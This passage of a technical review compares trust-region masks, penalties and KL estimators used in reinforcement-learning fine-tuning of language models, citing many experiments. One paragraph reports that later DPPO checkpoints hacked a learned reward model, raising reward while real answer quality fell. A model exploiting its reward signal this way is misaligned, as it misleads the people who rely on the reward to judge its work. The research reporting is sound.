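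Both versions give lower bounds on the true divergence, by the data-processing inequality, so the true divergence can exceed δ even when the estimate is below it. In the three-token example above, the binary estimate is zero, so it misses the change, as PPO does. A top-K estimate would detect it.

For total variation, the error of the top-K version is at most half the combined probability that the two policies give to the merged tokens. In one training run, the top 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability on average at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so the average error was well under 0.01. No similar bound exists for KL, since a merged token's probability can fall to zero under one policy and make the true KL infinite while the estimate stays small.

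The next table shows how far a sampled token's probability can move before each rule removes its gradient, at the thresholds used in the experiments.

| Rule | Rising from 0.0001 | Falling from 0.5 | Falling from 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.00012 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Binary total variation, δ = 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Binary total variation, δ = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Binary KL, δ = 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.35 | 0.92 |

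Ratio clipping and the binary total variation mask differ most on rare tokens. With δ = 0.2, the mask lets a token's probability rise from one in 10,000 to one in five within a single update. That is a small change in probability mass, but it matters if the token begins a kind of response that the earlier model almost never gave.

For dominant tokens, the total-variation mask with δ = 0.2 is no stricter than PPO. It also allows the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 that Qi and colleagues use as an example against clipping. PPO's lower limit of 0.8 would also block any falling token that this mask blocks. Most of the large total-variation runs used δ = 0.2, so their gains over clipping must come almost entirely from giving rare tokens more freedom. The KL version and total variation with δ = 0.15 are stricter on dominant tokens.

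#### What the experiments found

Qi and colleagues first tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should therefore approach 100% accuracy on them. Methods without any mask collapsed, even at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while DPPO came close to 100%.

The collapse was linked to a mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that computes gradients, which assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. The ratios of rare tokens are especially sensitive to this mismatch, so clipping can remove a token's gradient when training has hardly changed its probability. Many implementations recompute the old probabilities in the training software and measure ratios from those. In this test, clipping with recomputed probabilities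 collapsed, and so did the KL version of DPPO when Qi and colleagues switched its anchor to the recomputed policy. A ratio to that policy leaves out the mismatch, so Hilton and colleagues' finding that the anchor need not be the policy that collected the data does not apply here.

To find which updates destabilized training, Qi and colleagues added the weakest mask that would keep it stable. It was enough to block tokens with negative advantages whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more, which made up at most 0.5% of updates. When they relaxed the threshold to 0.8, training collapsed again. This is good evidence that a few large changes to probable tokens can make training collapse. But it doesn't show that PPO misses these changes, because a fall of 0.5 or more always gives a ratio of 0.5 or less, which PPO's mask also blocks.

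The larger experiments used about 13,000 mathematics problems and Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. DPPO learned faster and reached higher final accuracy than GRPO with clipping in all five settings, and GRPO collapsed in one of them. Top-20 estimates did no better than binary ones, so what the binary estimate misses did not noticeably harm accuracy. However, these scores do not measure changes in behaviour outside mathematics.

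Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a learned reward model. After 150 steps, DPPO had a reward of 51.3, against 36.7 for GRPO. They also tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of open-ended answers that adjusts for length. DPPO won 80.9% of comparisons, GRPO 77.1% and the initial model 59.4%. DPPO's reward reached 70.3 by step 450, but the later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The better mask around the behaviour policy made optimisation more efficient but did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

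### Penalties in place of masks

DPPO's mask, like PPO's, does not draw back a policy that has passed the threshold. A smooth penalty can.

*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) subtracts λ(r − 1)² from the objective for each sampled token. Since the average ratio under μ is 1, the average of (r − 1)² is the variance of the ratio. For small changes, half this variance approximates KL in either direction.

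The approximation fails for large changes to rare tokens. When a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, half the variance of the ratio is 0.49, while KL(π‖μ) is about 0.036 nats and KL(μ‖π) about 0.0095. The penalty is therefore more sensitive to rare tokens than KL, but unlike clipping, it covers the average over the whole distribution.

The coefficient λ, which was 0.04 in the experiments, determines how tightly the penalty limits the ratio. The penalty cancels the reward gradient at a ratio of 13.5 for a token with advantage 1, but they don't cancel at any positive ratio when the advantage is −1. The penalty therefore does little to stop that token's probability from falling towards zero.

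The results do not clearly favour the penalty over clipping. The comparison that best isolates the penalty's effect uses fresh data for both methods. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the penalty and GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit scored 27.8 and 28.0 on a 1-billion-parameter model, 57.6 and 57.5 on a 7-billion-parameter model, and 29.5 and 30.9 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A second version of the penalty method, which also reuses responses from the last four rounds, scored 34.2 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but was within about 1.2 points of clipping on the other two. Only one model showed a large gain, and reusing data may explain that gain as well as the penalty does.

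Yao and colleagues instead start from Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), an earlier method that scales the squared penalty by the size of the advantage. With the right coefficient, each token's best ratio is then exactly 1 + ε or 1 − ε, the edge of PPO's range. Their own method, divergence regularised policy optimisation (DRPO), multiplies the penalty by μ(a|s) as well. Each token's gradient then carries the weight

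1 − |π(a|s) − μ(a|s)|/δ

when the token has moved in the direction its advantage favours. If the token has moved the other way, the minus sign becomes a plus. The weight shrinks to zero at the boundary of DPPO's binary total-variation region and turns negative beyond it, which pulls the policy back.

The weight is also bounded, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. SPO uses |r − 1| in the same place, so its weights can grow without limit for rare tokens. This matters in practice because 7.8% of the tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter model had a probability of 0.01 or less.

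Yao and colleagues tested DRPO in six settings, with models from 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and several levels of numerical precision. It matched or exceeded the best accuracy of GRPO, SPO and DPPO in all six. Training without any restraint did well in some settings but lost accuracy in three, including a drop from 0.25 to 0.17 on a 4-billion-parameter model.

However, these experiments set δ to 12.5, and a probability can shift by at most 1, so the published formula keeps DRPO's weight between 0.92 and 1.08. The weight never reaches zero or turns negative, so the runs have no trust-region boundary and no reversed gradient. Even the smaller δ that Yao and colleagues tried, 2.5, keeps the weight between 0.6 and 1.4. The good results are therefore evidence for a mild reweighting of gradients, though it is surprising that an adjustment of at most 8% would separate stable runs from unstable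 ones. The experiments do not test a smooth limit on total variation, because DRPO does not impose one at these settings.

The same work shows that a penalty's name does not reliably indicate its effect. Yao and colleagues derive the weight that each sampled penalty puts on a token's gradient. With a KL penalty, the weight depends only on the ratio, as in PPO and SPO. With a total-variation penalty, the weight takes one of two values, depending on the direction in which the token's probability has moved but not on how far. Both penalties did worse than DRPO in the paper's tests.

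### The case for clipping

Clipping adds almost no computation because it needs only one ratio for each sampled token, which the objective already uses. It also works with any ordinary optimiser, whereas TRPO needs a second-order step.

Clipping also restrains the policy in practice, though it guarantees no limit. When Wang and colleagues widened PPO's clipping range to ε = 0.6, or removed clipping, the maximum ratios and KL divergences grew much larger, and learning failed on all of their simulated-robot tasks. In these experiments, the implementation details that Ilyas and colleagues credit for PPO's performance were not sufficient without a reasonably tight clip, though they may still be necessary.

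A method that follows the theory more closely also does not always get more reward. In the same tests, PPO's reward late in training on the simulated humanoid averaged 6,621, compared with 4,254 for TRPO and 3,612 for a version of PPO with a KL penalty. But PPO scored higher than TRPO on only three of the six tasks.

Lian trained the same base language models with PPO, GRPO and DAPO on an arithmetic game, then tested them on general reasoning benchmarks. All three methods use clipping, and all three improved on the base models. Clipping is therefore compatible with useful training, but we can't conclude that it caused the improvement because the comparison has no unclipped method.

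Saving computation is a strong reason to prefer clipping to TRPO, but a weak reason to prefer it to DPPO's binary mask or to early stopping. The mask uses the same two probabilities as the ratio, and early stopping adds only an average over numbers that PPO has already computed. Sun and colleagues found that stopping each batch's updates when an estimated KL became too large kept PPO's ratios well bounded on four tasks where the ratios otherwise spread widely. A developer can therefore keep clipping for its simplicity and measure divergence separately, without treating ε as a limit on how far the policy has moved.

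## Long responses: why per-token limits do not limit the whole

Suppose an update multiplies the probability of every token in a 1,000-token response by 1.01. Each token's ratio of new to old probability is then 1.01, well below PPO's usual limit of 1.2. But the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the whole response becomes 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely. If every ratio is 0.99 instead, the response becomes about 23,000 times less likely.

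These are extreme cases, because every token moves in the same direction. If each ratio is 1.01 or 0.99 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the probability of the response typically changes by about a third or less. But GRPO and similar methods give every token in a response the same advantage, so they push all its token probabilities in the same direction.

### Why the error bound grows with the square of length

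TRPO's theorem limits the error from evaluating the new policy in contexts that the behaviour policy visited. For a response of T tokens with a reward between 0 and 1, the same argument has four steps. Let α be the largest total variation between the two policies' next-token distributions in any context.

1. In any context, the average advantage of the new policy's tokens is at most 2α in size. This is because the behaviour policy's own tokens have an average advantage of zero, no advantage exceeds 1, and the two distributions differ by at most α.
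2. Before token t, the policies have had t − 1 chances to choose different tokens. The total variation between their distributions over contexts is therefore at most (t − 1)α.
3. Averaging a quantity of size 2α over the wrong contexts causes an error of at most 2 × 2α × (t − 1)α, or 4α²(t − 1), at token t.
4. Adding these errors over all T tokens gives 2T(T − 1)α².

By Pinsker's inequality, α² is at most D_max/2, where D_max is the largest token-level KL in any context. The error is therefore at most T(T − 1) · D_max. In an example from Li and colleagues, 4,096 tokens and a D_max of 10⁻⁴ nats give a bound of 1,677, even though the expected reward cannot change by more than 1. At the same D_max, the bound is below 1 only for responses of 100 tokens or fewer.

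### Tighter bounds, still above 1

Li and colleagues derive several tighter bounds. Their Pinsker-marginal bound improves the second step. By the chain rule, the KL between the two distributions over contexts is at most (t − 1) · D_max, so their total variation is at most √((t − 1) · D_max/2). This limit grows with the square root of t, and the total error is at most about (4/3) · T^1.5 · D_max.

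The mixed bound uses one figure for the whole response, the sequence-level KL. If this is S, the total variation between context distributions is at most √(S/2) at every position, and the error is at most 2T√(D_max · S). The adaptive bound instead uses the average total variation at each position, and uses the worst case only for the tokens that follow. It is smaller when the policies agree in most positions.

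The next table gives the bounds for the 4,096-token example, with S = 0.01 nats. The last column also assumes a maximum token-level total variation of 0.005 and a total variation of 0.05 between whole responses.

| Bound | Growth with length | Using KL only | Using total variation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Classical, with probabilities capped at 1 | T, for long responses | 113.8 | 79.9 |
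| Pinsker-marginal | T^1.5 | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | T, for fixed S | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Adaptive | Depends on the data | At most 35.0 | At most 24.7 |

None of the calculated values is below 1, although the best is 409 times smaller than the classical one and Li and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "non-vacuous". Certifying an improvement with the best value would require the estimated gain L to exceed 4.1. But if the total variation between whole responses is 0.05, the expected reward can change by at most 0.05.

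The mixed bound also depends heavily on the assumed value of S, which is about 40 times smaller than the total that 4,096 tokens could produce at 10⁻⁴ nats each. If every token reached that limit, the mixed KL bound would be 52, worse than the Pinsker-marginal bound. For 4,096 tokens, the Pinsker-marginal bound falls below 1 only when D_max is below about 0.000003 nats.

### A mismatch before the first update

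All these bounds assume that the two policies start out close, but in practice they may not. One reason is the training-inference mismatch seen in the DPPO experiments, which is a mismatch between the inference engine that generates responses and the trainer that computes gradients. It exists even when the two have identical weights, partly because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum.

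The differences can be large in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, because a small rounding difference can change which subnetworks process the token. Li and colleagues give an example in which a token's probability is 0.9 in the inference engine and about 0.001 in the trainer. If the two values were swapped, the ratio would be about 900. PPO's mask keeps the gradient of a token with a negative advantage and a high ratio, so the rounding difference would give this token's gradient about 900 times its normal weight in the update.

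*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measured the mismatch between training and inference in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest in a batch could reach about 1 nat. This is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, well outside PPO's clipping range, so a policy can violate the trust region before its first update.

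To test whether the mismatch is harmful, Zhong and colleagues built an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics problems, using each batch for a single update. With an ordinary engine, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the exact engine, the training reward reached 0.753 and the validation reward reached 0.534. The engine was the only difference between the runs, so this is strong evidence that the mismatch can cause collapse by itself.

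The usual safeguards did not prevent this. In GRPO runs on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, one version recomputed the old probabilities in the trainer, which removed the mismatch from the ratio. Its reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, and eventually to nearly zero. The estimated KL stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps because it was computed from the same ratio. In a version that used the inference engine's probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4. With the exact engine, the reward stayed near 0.93.

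One remedy is to weight each token by the trainer's probability for it divided by the inference engine's. But Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this corrects the choice of the next token in a given context, but not how often that context arises. A full correction would also multiply in the ratios of all the earlier tokens, and this product varies enormously over a long response. Zhong and colleagues came closest to the results of their exact engine by combining capped token weights with a rule that rejects whole responses when the accumulated mismatch is too large.

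#### Does the size of the mismatch matter?

A large mismatch over a whole response can be harmless. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) splits each token's log ratio exactly into a numerical discrepancy, which comes from the software, and a policy lag, which comes from updates made since the inference engine last received new weights.

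In one experiment, Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters trained on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. When the inference engine stored its weights at low precision, the discrepancy between its probabilities and the trainer's stayed near 0.02 nats per token. Over a long response it added up to 8.9 nats, a factor of more than 7,000 in probability. Even so, a correction that subtracts the average gradient under the inference engine's probabilities brought the smaller model to 46.5% accuracy, the same accuracy as training without low precision.

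Policy lag was more harmful. When the inference engine kept its initial weights throughout, training with the same correction ended at 12.2%. Li, Zhou and Lan explain this as a feedback loop in which the bias left by the correction enters the next update and increases the lag. The harm therefore depends on whether the gap grows with each update, as well as on its size.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows during training along with gradient noise, rather than being a fixed numerical error. Reducing the learning rate when the average response length surged kept training stable and gave better peak results than importance sampling. The two accounts may be compatible, since 40 steps are too few to show whether the numerical discrepancy would grow over a long run. The experiments with an exact engine show that the mismatch can start a collapse, and a lower learning rate may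 stop training from amplifying the mismatch.

### What dropping a token leaves in place

When a token's probability changes too much, PPO and DPPO remove that token's gradient. Li and colleagues note that this doesn't change the divergence, which depends on the two policies and not on which terms appear in the loss. The token also stays in the response. Suppose the inference engine samples a token to which the trainer gives a probability of 0.001. The mask removes that token's gradient, but the policy still trains on every later token, in a context it would rarely reach.

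Rejecting the whole response avoids training on those later tokens, but it doesn't change the current divergence either, because both policies are already fixed when the mask is applied. Both kinds of mask control which data the policy learns from, so they affect its distance from the behaviour policy only through later updates.

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of mask on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. Both masks used DPPO's binary KL with a threshold of 0.001. One removed any token whose KL was above the threshold, and the other removed any response whose average KL was above it.

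Training with the response mask was stable for 2,160 steps and ended at 53.1% accuracy on AMC23, a set of competition problems. With the token mask, accuracy peaked at 51.9% and fell to 26.3% by step 1,237, while the training reward dropped from 0.18 to 0.01.

This comparison doesn't show that token masks fail in general. A threshold of 0.001 is far stricter for a single token than for an average over a response, and it is one-fiftieth of the threshold DPPO used for binary KL. This token mask also removed tokens whichever way they had moved, including updates that would have brought the policy back. PPO and DPPO keep those updates.

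### Masking a response by its worst token

Trust Region Masking, the method of Li and colleagues, computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at every token of a response. If the largest value exceeds a threshold, the response contributes nothing to the update. This catches a single token with high KL that an average would hide, but it requires the inference engine's probabilities for the full vocabulary.

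The method's guarantee applies only if the threshold holds in every context the policy could reach, but a batch tests only the contexts it contains. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the mask rejects anything, this condition has failed and the bound no longer applies. They recommend keeping the acceptance rate above 70%, but at 70% the guarantee has already failed. They also derive a bound that doesn't need the condition, but it subtracts the rejection rate from the certified gain. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, rejecting 30% of responses would lower the certified gain by 0.3.

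The rule also rejects long responses more often. If each token has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the rule accepts 37% of 1,000-token responses but only 1.7% of 4,096-token ones. Training would then favour short answers for reasons unrelated to quality. Li and colleagues propose variants that average over the response to reduce this bias.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on mathematics problems and tested on AIME25, a set of competition problems. PPO clipping produced a larger gap between the inference engine and the trainer than plain importance weighting did, and scores fell. Masking by the largest token KL with a threshold of 0.05 kept training stable, as did masking by the mean token KL with a threshold of 0.001. With the thresholds doubled, each rule failed on its own, but using both together worked.

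These results support masking as a way to stabilise training, but the theory can't explain them. A threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the token KL in the worked example, and for a 4,096-token response it gives a Pinsker-marginal bound of about 2,600.

### Thresholds that depend on position

An early change affects more of the response than a late one. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error caused by a divergence at token t is proportional to T − t, the number of tokens still to come. Its method, cumulative prefix-divergence policy optimisation (CPPO), adds two rules to DPPO's token mask.

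Under the first rule, the limit on total variation is δ for the first token and rises steadily to 1.25δ for the last. This adjustment is mild compared with the theory, in which the effect of a change shrinks to zero by the last token. The second rule makes the limit for the next token stricter once the weighted average of the earlier divergences exceeds a second threshold. In one setting, the limit for a single token was 0.15 and the threshold for the weighted average was 0.015.

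The resulting error bound is smaller but still grows with T(T − 1). With these settings and an 8,000-token response, it is about 360,000, compared with 2.9 million for a uniform limit of 0.15. CPPO's theorem also assumes that the divergences stay within the limits, but CPPO is still a token mask, which only drops gradients when they don't.

Mao and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens for the smaller models and 16,000 for the largest. The table gives each method's best average accuracy on three years of AIME problems within the same number of steps.

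| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with ratio clipping | 27.91 | 8.89 | 23.96 | 38.19 |
| DPPO | 28.19 | 10.90 | 28.89 | 49.23 |
| Response mask, largest token KL | 25.21 | 9.72 | 26.73 | 20.27 |
| Response mask, mean token KL | 26.87 | 11.70 | 27.98 | 48.96 |
| CPPO | 31.88 | 12.78 | 31.11 | 54.79 |

CPPO scored highest on every model. Each of its two rules improved on DPPO alone, and the two together did best. Shuffling the position-dependent limits among the tokens reduced accuracy, so the gain depends on stricter limits early in the response. However, the scores come from each method's best checkpoint, so they don't show any later decline. For the base models, Mao and colleagues also set the budget from each response's own divergences, so a response with larger divergences could receive up to twice the minimum.

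The mask based on the largest token KL did worst on the 30-billion-parameter model. That model is a mixture of experts and wrote the longest responses, so routing errors and the bias against length may both have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The mask based on the mean did about as well as DPPO. Together with Hu and colleagues' results, this suggests that the choice of statistic and threshold matters at least as much as whether the mask removes tokens or responses.

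### A gate on the average

Hu and colleagues designed the FlashREINFORCE method for asynchronous training, where responses may come from a policy several updates old. It weights tokens by their probability ratios and rejects a response if the binary KL, averaged over its tokens, exceeds a threshold. This average doesn't automatically grow with length, and computing it requires only the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

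As in DPPO, the binary KL is only a lower bound on the full KL, so passing the gate puts no upper limit on the full KL, as Hu and colleagues state. Suppose the behaviour policy gives 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.001 each, and the new policy gives half of them 0.0019 and the other half 0.0001. The full KL(μ‖π) is 0.83 nats, but the binary KL averages 0.0008, which would pass the strictest threshold in the experiments, 0.001. Contexts with so many equally likely continuations are unusual, but the binary KL is weakest as a proxy when many tokens are plausible.

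Hu and colleagues tested the gate by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on responses about four updates old. After about 5,900 updates, accuracy on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 was 33.7% with the gate and 30.6% without it. The gated run was ahead at all seven evaluations after update 5,000.

However, the gate hardly reduced the measured drift. The average binary KL was 0.00090 with it and 0.00095 without it, both far below the threshold of 0.005. In another run, the gate rejected only 0.13% of responses, so it seems to work by removing a few outliers, with little effect on ordinary responses. The gate also wasn't always needed for stability. A 30-billion-parameter model trained without it still used its tools normally after 1,000 updates and scored 64.0%, against 66.5% and 64.7% for two gated versions.

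### Contexts that the behaviour policy never reaches

These rules all measure divergence on responses from the behaviour policy, so none can detect a change in contexts that only the new policy reaches. Li, Zhou and Lan found collapses of this kind in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The inference engine kept its initial weights, and the training method clipped ratios relative to those weights and corrected for numerical discrepancy. Two of three runs produced models that were less accurate than the initial model and wrote answers of only about 26 tokens. The KL from these two models to a model trained on fresh samples was no larger than the usual variation between runs when measured on contexts from the inference engine.

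In the trained model's own responses from the collapsed runs, about 90% of the sequence-level KL to the initial model came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.001. Before the collapses, the share was at most 14%.

The proposed solution is to copy the trainer's weights to the inference engine when the ratios become too uneven, meaning that 1 divided by the average squared ratio has fallen below one half. With this rule, all three runs stayed above the initial model's accuracy of 33.4% and averaged 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for training on fresh samples. Unlike a mask, copying the weights reduces the divergence. It does so by moving the behaviour policy to the trained policy, so it does not limit how far the trained policy can drift from the reference policy.

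## KL penalties for language models: the value reported and the gradient applied

The KL penalty in RLHF targets the sequence-level reverse KL to the reference policy, KL(π‖ρ). Training software estimates this divergence from the responses in a batch, reports the estimate as a measure of drift, and derives a gradient from it that should pull the policy back toward the reference. A formula that is right for one of these uses can be wrong for the other.

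### Three estimators

For a sampled token, let ℓ = log(π/ρ), the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that token in its context. Training libraries offer three estimates of the reverse KL in that context:

- k1 = ℓ
- k2 = ½ℓ²
- k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ, where e^(−ℓ) is ρ/π.

The first, k1, is the definition of KL applied to a single sample. Schulman (2020) explained in the blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* why k2 is a good estimate despite its bias, and how to remove the bias while keeping the noise low. The result is k3, which adds e^(−ℓ) − 1 to k1. This extra term averages zero over the policy's own samples, so the mean stays the same. The term is low when k1 is high, which can cancel much of the noise. k3 is also never negative, whereas k1 is negative for any token that the policy has made less likely.

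Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of each single-sample estimate for three trained policies.

| π(A), π(B) | True reverse KL | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 ± 0.0998 | 0.0050 ± 0.0005 | 0.0050 ± 0.0007 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.368 ± 0.659 | 0.285 ± 0.337 | 0.368 ± 0.674 |
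| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.685 | 0.685 ± 0.218 | 0.259 ± 0.603 | 0.685 ± 15.6 |

When the policies are close, the standard deviation of k3 is about 150 times smaller than that of k1. When the policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, k3 no longer has an advantage. When the probability of B is close to zero, k3 is far worse than k1, because its value for a single sample of B is about 493. Nine times out of ten, a batch of 100 tokens from this context contains no B, and the average k3 in those batches is 0.19, less than a third of the true KL divergence.

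*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reports the same weakness in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. Single-sample estimates gave 6.76 ± 0.16 nats with k1 and 6.28 ± 2.54 nats with k3 computed from the probabilities of whole responses. The wide spread in k3 came from negative reviews, which were likely under the original model but which the tuned model almost never wrote. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low mean to numerical instability, though the two-token example suggests that missing rare samples could also lower it. Libraries usually compute k3 token by token, which makes extreme values less common.

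### Two parts of the gradient

For k1 or k3, the KL is the sum over outputs of π(y) · k(y). The product rule gives its gradient two parts:

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π].

The first part arises because π appears in the formula for k. The second arises because a change in the policy changes how often it produces each sample.

Training applies a different part of the gradient depending on where the programmer puts the estimate k. If k is in the loss, automatic differentiation treats the samples as given and produces only E[∇k]. If k is subtracted from the reward, it acts as a fixed number multiplying ∇log π, which produces only E[k · ∇log π].

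For k1, the first part is the average of ∇log π, which is Σ π∇log π = Σ ∇π, the gradient of the total probability. Since the total probability is always 1, the first part is zero. So k1 in the reward supplies the whole gradient, while k1 in the loss adds only noise, however large β is. The logged KL value can still be correct in both cases.

Tang and Munos (2025) warn in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating KL estimates may affect several open-source projects, including the TRL library. In their small test with 100 possible outputs, including the k1 estimator in the loss made the KL grow, probably because random steps that average zero can still move the model away from its starting point.

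The next table gives the average gradient with respect to the log-odds of A for the policy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The true gradient is 0.198, and a positive value pulls the policy back towards the reference.

| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| k3 | 0.400 | −0.202 |

With k3 in the reward, the gradient has the wrong sign. The value of k3 is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B, the token that the policy underweights relative to the reference. Subtracting k3 from the reward makes B even less likely, so the penalty moves the policy further from the reference. The two entries for k3 add up to 0.198, as the product rule requires.

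### What k3 in the loss optimises

GRPO popularised using k3 in the loss. In the two-token example, its average gradient is 0.400, the same as that of the forward KL. Tang and Munos prove that the two gradients match for any single choice among outputs, and they call the effect incidental. The average gradient comes entirely from e^(−ℓ) − 1, the term added to reduce noise. Doubling that term would double the average gradient but leave the average estimate unchanged.

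Forward KL leads to a different optimal policy. Instead of the exponential tilt, the optimum is

π(y) = β · ρ(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the earlier example of an odd response that the reference policy writes 1% of the time and that alone earns a reward of 1.

| β | Odd response under reverse KL | Odd response under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
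| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |

The forward penalty is weaker at high β and stronger at low β, so a value of β tuned for one penalty does not carry over to the other.

For whole responses, k3 in the loss gives a sum of token-level forward-KL gradients over contexts sampled from the trained policy. The sequence-level forward-KL gradient requires contexts sampled from the reference policy, so k3 does not give that gradient either. Tang and Munos note that the sum is not even part of the gradient of any standard sequence-level divergence. If the trained policy no longer begins answers in a way the reference policy often does, the later parts of such answers do not affect the penalty.

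Sampling from the reference policy would avoid this problem. As *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) explains, the sampling distribution is then fixed, so it contributes no gradient term that could be omitted. Both k1 and k3, written for the forward direction, then give correct forward-KL gradients when used in the loss. But this requires a separate set of responses, and it penalizes forward KL instead of the intended reverse KL.

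### The missing future term

A response of T tokens has a log ratio of ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T, and the gradient of its log-probability is also a sum over tokens. Multiplying the two sums gives a term for every pair of positions. Terms that pair a token with an earlier log ratio average zero, because the earlier log ratio is already settled when the policy chooses the token. What remains is

∇KL = E[ Σₜ ∇log πₜ · (ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓ_T) ],

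where πₜ is the probability of token t in its context. The gradient thus charges each token for its own log ratio and for every later one. A token-by-token penalty in the loss omits the later ones.

For example, suppose both policies choose A or B as the first token with probability 0.5 each. Their second-token distributions are identical after A but have a KL divergence of 2 nats after B, so the sequence-level KL is 0.5 × 2 = 1 nat. Choosing B less often would reduce it, but the gradient of a token-level penalty doesn't lower the probability of B, because the first-token distributions already match. The penalty acts only on the second token, where the reward gradient may oppose it.

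If the second-token distributions stay as they are, the exact gradient would reduce B's probability from 50% to about 12%. The first token would then have some divergence, but the total would fall to 0.57 nats. The token-level penalty would leave the total at 1 nat.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that the omission affects a broad family of token-level divergences and occurs even when every sample comes from the current model. RLHF with PPO can avoid the omission by subtracting k1 from the reward at each token, because PPO then credits each token with the rewards that follow it. DPOK, a method for image generators, drops a similar term.

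### Why accounts of k2 conflict

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training with reinforcement learning, describes k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss as having equivalent gradients. Tang and Munos consider a different target, the sequence-level gradient, and show that token-level penalties, which is usually how k2 in the loss is applied, give at most part of it.

The gradient of ½ℓ² is ℓ∇log π, which averages to the true reverse-KL gradient for a single choice. *Advantage Matching* (2026) proves the equivalence for one state, which in a language model means one context. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) obtains the correct gradient for a complete output by squaring the log ratio of the whole output. With two tokens, that square is

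½(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)² = ½ℓ₁² + ½ℓ₂² + ℓ₁ℓ₂.

A token-level penalty contains only the first two terms and omits ℓ₁ℓ₂, whose gradient is ℓ₂∇ℓ₁ + ℓ₁∇ℓ₂. The ℓ₁∇ℓ₂ term averages to zero, but the ℓ₂∇ℓ₁ term would penalize the first token for the divergence that follows it, and the token-level penalty leaves this out.

Using k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient for token-level KL with the contexts held fixed. For sequence-level KL, the gradient is correct only if the log ratio is summed over the whole response before squaring. But the value of that whole-response k2 is useless as a measure of drift. If every response has a log ratio of 40, the KL is 40 nats and k2 is half of 40 squared, or 800.

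### Results from training runs

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, using fresh samples and setting β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

| Setting | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β, on both models |
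| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β tested except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether it was stable at 0.1. The stable runs performed much like runs without a penalty, as expected when the penalty's gradient averages zero. The instability probably comes from gradient noise, which grows with β.

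Shah and colleagues also put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. Qwen then trained normally at β = 0.1, and after 150 steps this setting gave the best results of those they compared on tasks outside mathematics. This supports the two-part account of k3's failure, and it shows that using k3 only in the reward does damage because it applies only half of the gradient.

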